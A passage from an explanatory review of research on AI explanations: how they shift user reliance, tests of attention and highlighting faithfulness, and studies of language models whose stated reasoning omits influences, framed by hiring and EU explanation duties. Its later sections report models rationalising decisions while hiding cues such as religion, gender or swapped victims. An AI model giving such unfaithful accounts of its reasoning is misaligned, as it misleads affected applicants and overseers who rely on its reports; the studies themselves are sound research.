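| Right labels she accepts | 56 | 72 | 35 | 45 |
| Wrong labels she rejects | 10 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Right final labels | 66 | 77 | 60 | 57.5 |

When the model is right 80 times, explanations raise her accuracy from 66% to 77%, even though she catches 5 of its 20 errors instead of 10. When it is right only 50 times, the same change in her behaviour lowers her accuracy from 60% to 57.5%.

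If p is the share of right labels, a the share of these that she accepts, and b the share of wrong labels that she accepts, her accuracy is

p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

Explanations increase a by 0.20 and b by 0.25, so they improve her accuracy if 0.20p is greater than 0.25(1 − p), which is true when the model is right more than about 56% of the time. An experimenter who used a model with 80% accuracy would report that explanations help, and one who used a model with 50% accuracy would report that they harm, although in both experiments the explanations made her more willing to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong.

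*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this pattern in an experiment with an AI system that drew on several modalities, or types of data, and gave correct advice in 75% of trials. Some participants saw only the system's overall advice. Others also saw separate advice for each modality, explanations in ordinary language, or both. Participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials with overall advice alone, 63.9% with explanations added, and 66.9% with both additions. The groups differed only in how often they followed the advice, not in how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice. A participant who always followed the advice would have scored 75%, higher than any of the four groups.

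### From highlighted reviews to language models

Earlier experiments differed in how well the system performed compared with the people using it. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) tested how well people could spot deceptive hotel reviews with a model's help. People are poor at this task, and the model was much better. Highlighting words without revealing the model's label made participants only slightly more accurate. They improved far more when they saw the label, which they could copy.

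When a model is more accurate than its users, following it is usually their best policy, so a rise in their accuracy doesn't show that they can recognise its mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore used systems about as accurate as the participants, who judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test. The systems' advice helped participants, but adding explanations didn't help them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

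*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations written by an LLM. Participants used them to check factual claims and relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Explanations that argued both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance. As Kim and colleagues note, the experiment was small, with 16 participants per condition, so it could miss moderate differences.

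### Explanations, sources and contradictions in LLM answers

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 308 adults in the United States. They registered the design and analysis beforehand, which made it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Participants answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with the help of responses from "Theta", an invented LLM. Real LLM products had supplied the material for the responses in advance. The researchers varied three features, each with two settings:

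- Theta's answer was right or wrong.
- The response did or did not contain an explanation.
- The response did or did not contain links to sources.

This gives eight combinations, and every participant saw each one once, in random order. This within-subjects design compares each person's behaviour under different conditions, which reduces the influence of differences between people. The questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, came from two children's books of surprising facts. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the participants had answered any given question correctly.

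| Content of the response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right final answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average for right and wrong answers, since each made up half of the responses. Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, whose right answers were surprising and whose wrong answers sounded more plausible.

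Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. In the statistical model, an explanation multiplied the odds of accepting a right answer by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.60, p = 0.002). Explanations slightly improved overall accuracy because the increase was larger for right answers, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two increases. The experiment is good evidence that explanations increase reliance, but it leaves uncertain whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

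When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation also raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale, though only 17.2% of their final answers were right. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%. Explanations may therefore discourage questions that would expose a mistake.

Sources on their own had a different effect, raising acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. This difference was significant (interaction coefficient −0.83, p = 0.002). When sources accompanied an explanation, people accepted fewer wrong answers than with the explanation alone.

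The best combination depends on how often the LLM is right. If people kept accepting answers at the rates in the table, sources alone would lead to more correct decisions when the LLM was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, adding an explanation would do better, because the additional right answers people accepted would outnumber the additional wrong ones. If a company had a highly accurate LLM and wanted only to maximize correct decisions, it would add the explanation, but its users would then miss more of the LLM's errors.

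Sources also help people who do not read them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but did not open any. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even though they supported the answer only weakly, so bad sources could have the opposite effect.

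People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes but then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers had not planned the contradictions. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained one, and those three questions may have been easier in other ways.

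These explanations give reasons why an answer is right, but don't necessarily describe how the LLM produced it. In a preliminary study with 16 people, many participants took ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, particularly when it set out steps or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about LLMs firmly rejected that idea. A recruiter who reads an LLM's fluent reason for rejecting an applicant may likewise assume that it describes how the LLM reached its answer.

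### Showing people the model's reasoning text

Many products show users an LLM's reasoning text (its chain of thought) or a summary of it. *Watching AI Think* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people could inspect and edit a model's chain of reasoning. They felt more in control, more confident and more aware of the assumptions behind the reasoning, but these feelings do not establish whether they also catch more mistakes.

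*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. Everyone judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

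| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures do not support this for reasoning texts, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both, but by under 4 points for wrong answers. The researchers also calculated "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest without any explanation, at 47.3%, and lowest with arguments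 for and against, at 40.9%.

The arguments for and against were the only explanations that clearly moved both acceptance rates in the right direction. But each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements, so chance could easily produce a 7-point difference, such as the drop from 54.2% to 46.9%. The result is more credible because Si and colleagues had also found that two-sided explanations reduced overreliance, though their experiment was also small.

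Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. One-sided arguments were rated best, with 83.0% called helpful, even though a different model had written them afterwards. The model had produced the reasoning texts on the way to its answer, but participants called only 56.5% of them helpful. Reasoning texts may not be faithful either, but people clearly could not tell from reading an explanation whether it was connected to the process that led to the answer. When they found a reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged only 55.8% correctly.

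In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined whether people notice flaws in a model's reasoning. They showed each of 800 online participants one case: a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. In some cases, they altered sound reasoning by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

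Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound texts, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 3.23 for sound reasoning, 2.86 when a step was missing and 2.22 when a detail was invented. Trust was therefore lower when the reasoning was flawed, and it fell further for invented details, which participants noticed more often than missing steps.

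Trust was even more closely related to whether people agreed with the verdict (a correlation of 0.82). People who agree may not look for mistakes, or people who find a mistake may stop agreeing, and the correlation doesn't show which. Park and colleagues assigned the wording at random, so its effect is clearer. Phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds of people reporting an error by about 40% and left trust and agreement almost unchanged.

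Missing steps were also the most frequent error when six models reasoned without interference. This is worrying for a company that relies on recruiters to check explanations, because an explanation can leave out the applicant's postcode without containing any false or contradictory sentences.

### When explanations make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the likely benefit. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, they have little reason to read it and may just accept the output. The researchers tested this by having an AI system propose ways out of mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the proposed route much easier than solving the maze.

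This fits the contradictions in the study by Kim and colleagues. A reader who sees both population figures in the same paragraph can reject the claim about Brazil with a rough division. Checking a link takes longer. Participants who opened one averaged 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who ignored the links, and most participants decided that checking was not worthwhile.

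*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested reasoning texts designed so that readers could verify each step. Its 80 participants, who worked on mathematical word problems, found these texts more useful and easier to use than ordinary ones. But they did not trust the texts significantly more, judge the answers more accurately or correct more mistakes. The paper suggests that the texts' considerably greater length may have offset the benefit of clearer explanations.

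In hiring, how easily a recruiter can check a model's decision depends on the reason given. If the model rejects an applicant because she "has no accounting qualification" and points to the relevant part of her CV, the recruiter can check this in seconds. If it highlights "career gap", the recruiter can confirm just as quickly that the gap exists, but this doesn't show whether the applicant would be a bad accountant. Explanations are therefore likely to help recruiters more with errors of fact than with errors of judgement.

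A meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that, across many tasks, people did better on average with an AI system that explained its outputs than with no support, but only slightly better than with a system that gave its output without explanation. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself, as one would expect if the effort of checking matters more than the format.

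### The limits of short experiments with paid participants

Most of these participants had little to lose. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75 regardless of how many questions they got right, and Palod and colleagues paid a bonus of at most $2 for good judgement. Jacovi and Miller's account of trust requires a person to accept a risk, and a quarter of a dollar is a very small risk. These experiments therefore provide better evidence about reliance than about trust. Recruiters might check more carefully if they had to answer for a bad appointment, or less carefully if they had hundreds of letters to read before a deadline.

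How often people open sources can depend heavily on the setting. In the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, participants thought aloud on a video call with a researcher and opened sources in 63.8% of the cases where they had them. In the online experiment, participants did so in 25.8% of such cases. The presence of an observer and the freedom to talk to ChatGPT may both have contributed to the difference. An employer cannot infer from either rate how often its own staff would open a source on an ordinary working day.

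Participants also had no time to learn. In the experiment with Theta, they took about 15 minutes to answer eight questions and never found out which answers were right. Someone who uses the same system for months may discover that it misreads dates and start checking them, or may see so few errors that she stops checking. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations might improve people's own judgement by drawing their attention to the relevant features of a task. An experiment without feedback or repetition could miss this benefit.

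The tasks also make it hard to predict what experienced professionals would do. Researchers often chose questions that participants could not answer, so that the explanation would matter. They also often made the system wrong half the time to observe enough errors, but a company would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong so often. Recruiters also know their field, and may recognise a bad reason that someone unfamiliar with accounting would accept. They might also use their expertise to defend a prejudice against career gaps.

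Studies of everyday use have the opposite weakness. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examines real conversations with LLMs, in which explanations, sources and expressions of uncertainty are mixed together. The records show what users write next, but mostly not what they believe or decide afterwards. A user who stops asking questions may have checked the answer elsewhere, accepted it without checking, or given up.

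## Tests of whether explanations report what the system did

To find out whether "career gap" affected the model's output, researchers have to test the model, because they can't learn this by watching a recruiter at work. They change something in the text or in the network, run the model again, and compare the result with what the explanation would lead them to expect. The results matter both for warranted trust and for the European duty to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data.

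### The dispute over attention weights

Many text classifiers of the late 2010s contained an attention layer. They worked in four steps:

1. Turn each word into a list of numbers.
2. Read these lists forwards and backwards, and produce a new list for each word that also reflects the words around it.
3. Give each word an attention weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. Average the lists using these weights, and compute the output from the average.

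Developers often coloured the words with the highest attention weights and presented them as the reason for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) wrote in *Attention is not Explanation* that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally tested whether attention weights explain outputs in this way. They argued that if the weights were a faithful explanation, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the output.

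To test agreement, they left out each word in turn and recorded how much the output changed. They also calculated gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's numbers. They compared both resulting rankings with the ranking by attention weight using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, τ averaged about 0.37 with the gradients and 0.30 with the leave-one-out scores. For messages about hockey and baseball, the averages were between 0.05 and 0.14. In a simpler network that treated each word separately in step 2, weights and gradients agreed much more closely, with a τ of about 0.65 on both sets of texts. Mixing the words in step 2 therefore probably causes much of the disagreement, because a high weight on "gap" is a weight on a list of numbers that also contains information about the neighbouring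 words.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network but replaced its attention weights. In a negative film review containing the words "what a waste of time", the network gave "waste" a high weight. They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and produced practically the same output, and argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

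Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but rejected the second. The parameters that produce a network's attention weights are trained together with its other parameters, so substituting other weights reveals little about the trained network. The film reviews in the data also averaged 179 words, and the output for each was a single number, so many different sets of weights were bound to produce the same result. In their view, attention offers one explanation of an output, but not the only one.

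They proposed tests of their own. First they forced the network to weight all words equally, to see whether it needed attention at all. On one set of news articles its score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so such data could not settle the question. Then they trained complete networks to imitate the original outputs while using attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. Such networks existed, but their weights differed less from the originals than those that Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they supplied various weights to a simple model that looked at each word in isolation:

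| Weights supplied to the simple model | Score on diabetes records | Score on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From a network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. The original weights helped most, so they must contain some information about which words matter. But on a set of anaemia records, the deliberately different weights worked just as well (0.932 against 0.931).

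Neither paper showed that the word with the highest weight decided a particular case. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both positions rest mainly on experiments. Those experiments used networks with one attention layer, so the results do not apply directly to current language models, which have many.

A company that sent a rejected applicant its model's attention weights would disclose numbers the model used. But it would probably still fail to explain the procedure actually applied, because she could not tell from the weights which of her data counted against her.

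### Removing the highlighted words

Leaving words out also works for highlighting that doesn't come from attention. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven sets of texts in which people had marked the passages that supported the right answer, and proposed two scores for faithfulness:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words only)

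Here p is the probability the model assigns to its original prediction. If the highlighted words led to the prediction, removing them should lower p a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. Keeping only those words should hardly lower p, so a low sufficiency score is good, although the name suggests the opposite.

Suppose a hiring model rejects a letter and a highlighter marks "career gap" in red. An examiner runs three versions of the letter:

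| Text | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|
| Full letter | 0.90 |
| Letter without "career gap" | 0.85 |
| "career gap" alone | 0.40 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so the highlighting fails both tests, however reasonable it looks to a recruiter. If the probability fell to 0.30 without the applicant's postcode and was 0.80 with the postcode alone, highlighting the postcode would pass both tests, with a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.10, even though it would look odd.

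A low comprehensiveness score doesn't prove that the career gap was irrelevant. If the letter also mentions "two years away from the profession", the model may still detect the gap after the examiner deletes the red words. The score then correctly indicates that the highlighting is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the model ignores gaps. To test whether it does, the examiner has to remove every reference to the gap.

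The scores also depend on how many words are highlighted. Methods such as LIME give every word a score, and somebody has to decide where the highlighting stops. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. For a classifier of film reviews, they found:

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people's markings | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
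|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, and LIME scored best on each of the two measures of faithfulness on six. On a dataset of factual claims, attention did hardly better than random scores on either measure. DeYoung and colleagues also cite research showing that developers can make an explanation hide what a model uses.

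LIME has an advantage on this test because it calculates its scores in almost the same way, by deleting words and recording the change in probability. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, wrote a program that searches directly for the words that score best on the test. With the same amount of computation, it was the only method they tried, LIME included, that consistently beat a random search. It improved on the next best method by up to 17 points for comprehensiveness. A good score may therefore mean only that a method is good at finding words whose deletion changes the model's output.

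*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes the two scores as widely adopted, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to study whether removing attention layers from LLMs makes explanations less faithful.

These scores are useful for checking a legal explanation mainly because an examiner can calculate them for a single letter without inspecting the model's internals. If a company tells an applicant that her career gap was decisive, but deleting the mention of it lowers the probability of rejection by only 0.05, the company needs to explain the discrepancy. A large fall would be good evidence that the words mattered, but it would not show what rule the model applied, such as whether it penalises all gaps or only those without a stated reason. The law also sets no minimum score, so a court would have to decide how large a fall is sufficient.

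### Whether edited text is a fair test

A text that consists only of the words "career gap" is unlike the complete letters the model was trained on, so the output of 0.40 may reflect how the model handles unusual input more than how it treats career gaps. Researchers call such inputs "out of distribution" because they fall outside the range of texts in the training data.

In the usual form of this objection, Sara Hooker and her colleagues argue that when the probability falls after a deletion, researchers cannot tell whether the model has lost important information or is reacting to an unfamiliar kind of text. Hase and colleagues think this is not quite right. For one trained model, the deletion certainly caused the fall, but the model never learned how to respond to such texts, so its response depends on accidents such as the random numbers its training started from. People expect highlighting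 to show what a model has learned from data, and here it partly reflects those accidents.

Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder and sees how the output changes. Each text is only one word, so the researcher always compares the model's output for that word with its output for the placeholder alone. The placeholder never appeared in the training data, so the second output is close to arbitrary, and so is every explanation based on it.

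Researchers have offered several replies:

- **Replace words instead of deleting them.** *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations put a neutral item in place of each deleted word to keep the text at its original length. The result can still be unlike anything in the training data.
- **Remove words only partly.** *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses "soft" versions of both scores. They blank out a random part of each word's list of numbers, and the word's importance score determines how large that part is likely to be.
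- **Train the model on incomplete texts.** Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text with most of its words removed, keeping between 5% and 50% of them at random. The models then coped much better with such texts, and their accuracy on ordinary ones fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also relies on training. Many language models are trained to guess hidden words in texts where 12% or 15% of the words are hidden, but deletion tests may hide anything from none to all of them. The paper proposes further training that covers the whole range, followed by a statistical check that the edited texts are no longer unusual for the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts how edits to the input change the output and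 the model's training covered edits of that kind.

Training the model on incomplete letters is the most thorough reply, but it comes too late for an applicant whom an ordinary model has already rejected, because the retrained model is not the one that judged her letter. A company that expects to have to explain the procedure actually applied would need to train its model this way before using it. If it has not, an examiner can at least prefer small edits. Deleting two words from a 300-word letter leaves a more natural text than deleting the other 298, so the 0.05 in the hiring example should get more weight than the 0.50.

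### Reasons that language models leave out

An LLM that explains its decision in a paragraph does not highlight any words, so an examiner cannot test the explanation by deleting them. Judging the paragraph by how sensible it sounds is risky, because a plausible explanation may not report what the system did. In one answer that Shailya and colleagues tested, on whether to give young patients kidneys from elderly donors, the explanation scored 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness.

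Researchers can instead add something to the input that changes the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions it. For example, they can add the sentence "My teacher believes the answer is A" to the end of a multiple-choice question. If the model switches from B to A, the sentence must have influenced it. An explanation that argues for A without mentioning the teacher is unfaithful, even if every statement in it is true.

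An early study by Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models' explanations left out features that had influenced their answers, according to the summary in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026). *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Cheah and colleagues, that paper's test covers only cases in which a cue changed the answer. A model that mentioned every cue, including those that made no difference, would therefore get a perfect score.

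A planted cue also differs from the influences that worry applicants. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that are already present in ordinary applications. Their method has four steps:

1. An LLM reads 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's gender or tone.
2. For each attribute, an LLM writes two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without it, and leaves the rest unchanged.
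3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning. If the attribute makes no difference, the decision should change equally often in either direction. A statistical test determines whether it changes more often in one.
4. Another LLM reads the reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. If more than 30% of these texts cite the attribute as a reason, the researchers discard it, because the model has disclosed it often enough.

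What remains is an attribute that affects decisions and that the reasoning mostly doesn't mention. Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to hiring, loans and university admissions, using seven models released in 2025. In the hiring task, the models decided whether to interview applicants for a software engineering job, based on 1,336 résumés. The table gives the largest unmentioned effect for each model, in percentage points of the share of applicants whom the model would interview:

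| Model | In favour of women | In favour of Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | none found | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | none found |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | none found |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none found | 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

A model with the result "None found" may still have treated the two groups differently, often because the effect existed but the reasoning mentioned the attribute. Every unmentioned effect of gender or race in the three tasks favoured women or minorities. The method also found influences that nobody had specified in advance. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description included no language requirement, and Gemma 3 27B approved 4.4 percentage points more loans when the application had a formal tone.

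A model's stated reasoning can adapt to its decision. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, and its stated reason was that the debt was too high for the income. It approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

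The evidence for such effects is fairly strong but imperfect. To validate the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, and the method detected 85% of these planted biases. But an LLM writes the paired applications and may change more than the intended attribute. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for this or similar reasons, and some faulty pairs probably got through. About a third of the confidence intervals for the reported effects include zero.

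The 30% rule is lenient in that it counts a text as mentioning an attribute even if the text dismisses it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's likely ethnicity, and in one case added that it was "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If ethnicity did affect the decision, that explanation would be worse than one that left ethnicity out, because it would deny a reason that the model had used.

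A particular applicant can't learn from these results whether her gender affected the decision. An effect of 5 points means most applicants would have received the same decision either way. An examiner could find out by changing only her name and pronouns and running the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the decision changes and the explanation doesn't mention gender, the explanation has left out part of the procedure that was applied. A company therefore cannot meet its duty just by forwarding the model's own account of its reasons.

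### Predicting the model from its explanation

Another kind of test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case, as it should if it states the model's real criteria. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation. People can often guess a model's output without any explanation, which was a weakness of the early versions. Hase, Zhang, Xie and Bansal (2020) therefore measured how much more accurate people's predictions were with the explanation than without it.

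The choice of cases also affects what a test measures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from earlier research in which a model states that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. An observer must then predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. To do so, she needs to know what the model believes about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't mention. Such a case tests her knowledge of the model's beliefs more than the faithfulness of its explanation.

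Mayne and colleagues avoided this by using pairs of real cases that differ in at most two features. They took 7,000 pairs from seven datasets, which cover subjects such as heart disease, income and whether an employee will leave a company, and turned the records into short descriptions. The test runs as follows:

1. One of 18 language models decides the first case and explains its decision.
2. Five other models act as observers. Each sees the first case, the decision and the second case, and predicts how the model will decide the second case.
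3. The observers predict again, this time with the explanation.
4. The model decides the second case, and the researchers count the correct predictions.

Since an observer who is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, they divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of every 30 errors, a normalised gain of 30%. In the experiment, explanations from every model raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain was between 11.0% and 36.5%. The normalised gain depended strongly on the subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

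Explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction in 15.1% of cases for Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although an observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue straight.

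An explanation can be useful, though, without drawing on the model's knowledge of itself. Someone who knows medicine might guess which symptoms matter for heart disease and write an equally helpful explanation. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families, so the replacements provided almost nine tenths of the benefit.

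Of these tests, this one comes closest to the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which tells people how far different data would have led to a different result. It measures whether readers, or at least language models acting as readers, can work that out from the explanation. But a good average would not protect every applicant. If 6% of explanations in hiring were as misleading as those in the experiment, 24 of 400 applicants would draw the wrong conclusion about what to change. The company can avoid much of this risk by editing an applicant's letter, running the model on the edited version and telling her the actual result.

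### How explanations can be informative and incomplete

These findings can all be true, because a model's explanation can give several real reasons and leave out another. Suppose a hiring model decides mainly on accounting experience and recent employment, and its explanations include both factors but omit that it also slightly favours women. If the company changed the names on 400 men's applications to women's names, 16 rejections would become invitations and nothing else would change.

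An observer who relied on the explanations and ignored gender would predict 384 of these 400 results correctly, or 96%. The explanations would rightly do well in a prediction test, since they convey the criteria that decide most cases. They would also rightly fail the test of Arcuschin and colleagues, which checks specifically for the omitted attribute.

The studies also test different influences. Planted cues test whether a model discloses something that should not have affected it. Mayne and colleagues mostly vary features that are relevant to the task, such as chest pain or overtime, which a model has no obvious incentive to conceal. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how faithfulness in these harmless settings relates to faithfulness where a model might have such an incentive. In the income data, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when race, sex or age differed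 between the two cases than when they were the same. This is mildly reassuring about large concealed effects, but such a test could easily miss an effect of 3 to 5 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues also argue that tests with planted cues become less informative as models improve, because the cues change newer models' answers less often. If a cue changes only a handful of answers, researchers have few explanations to examine. A model that ignores the teacher's opinion may still react to an applicant's name, so good results with planted cues don't rule out the omissions that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

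A recruiter who wants a general idea of how the model decides can therefore get some use from explanations that leave out gender, but a rejected applicant should not accept them as complete. If her result depended on gender, the missing reason is the one she most needs to contest the decision.

### Training models to disclose their reasons

Developers could try to reduce such omissions through training. Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that meet a given criterion. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and recorded whether this changed the model's answer. They then rewarded the model if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or if it left out an insertion that had made no difference.

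The measure of success was the correlation, over a whole set of questions, between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose an insertion changes the answer to 50 of 100 questions. If the explanations mention it in 40 of those 50 cases and in 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6. A model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would score zero, whereas always mentioning it would earn a perfect score on a test that counts only the cases where the answer changed.

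Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters, scored close to zero before training. Training on hints, such as the teacher's opinion, raised their scores to 0.664 and 0.607, and training on random words raised them to 0.536 and 0.404. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but mostly not to another kind of insertion. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.178 on hints, and Qwen3 showed no comparable effect. A company that trained its hiring model to disclose the influence of career gaps could not assume that the model would also disclose the influence of postcodes.

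In a related experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned to detect this influence fairly well, but their written explanations still often denied or omitted it.

The gains may be smaller than they look. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions changed the models' answers, and they did not update these records. Training may have altered the answers, so that an insertion that once changed an answer no longer did. Cheah and colleagues concede that part of the improvement may come from answers shifting towards the old records rather than from more honest explanations. They also detected mentions by looking for forms of the inserted word, which would miss a paraphrase. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, particularly when they did not mention the insertion,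 which could give readers less information.

If a company retrains its model after rejecting someone, the new model's explanations might reflect its reasons more reliably, but it might also decide her case differently. To explain the procedure it actually applied to her letter, the company would have to keep the old model and test the explanation against it.

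## Tests of whether affected people can use an explanation

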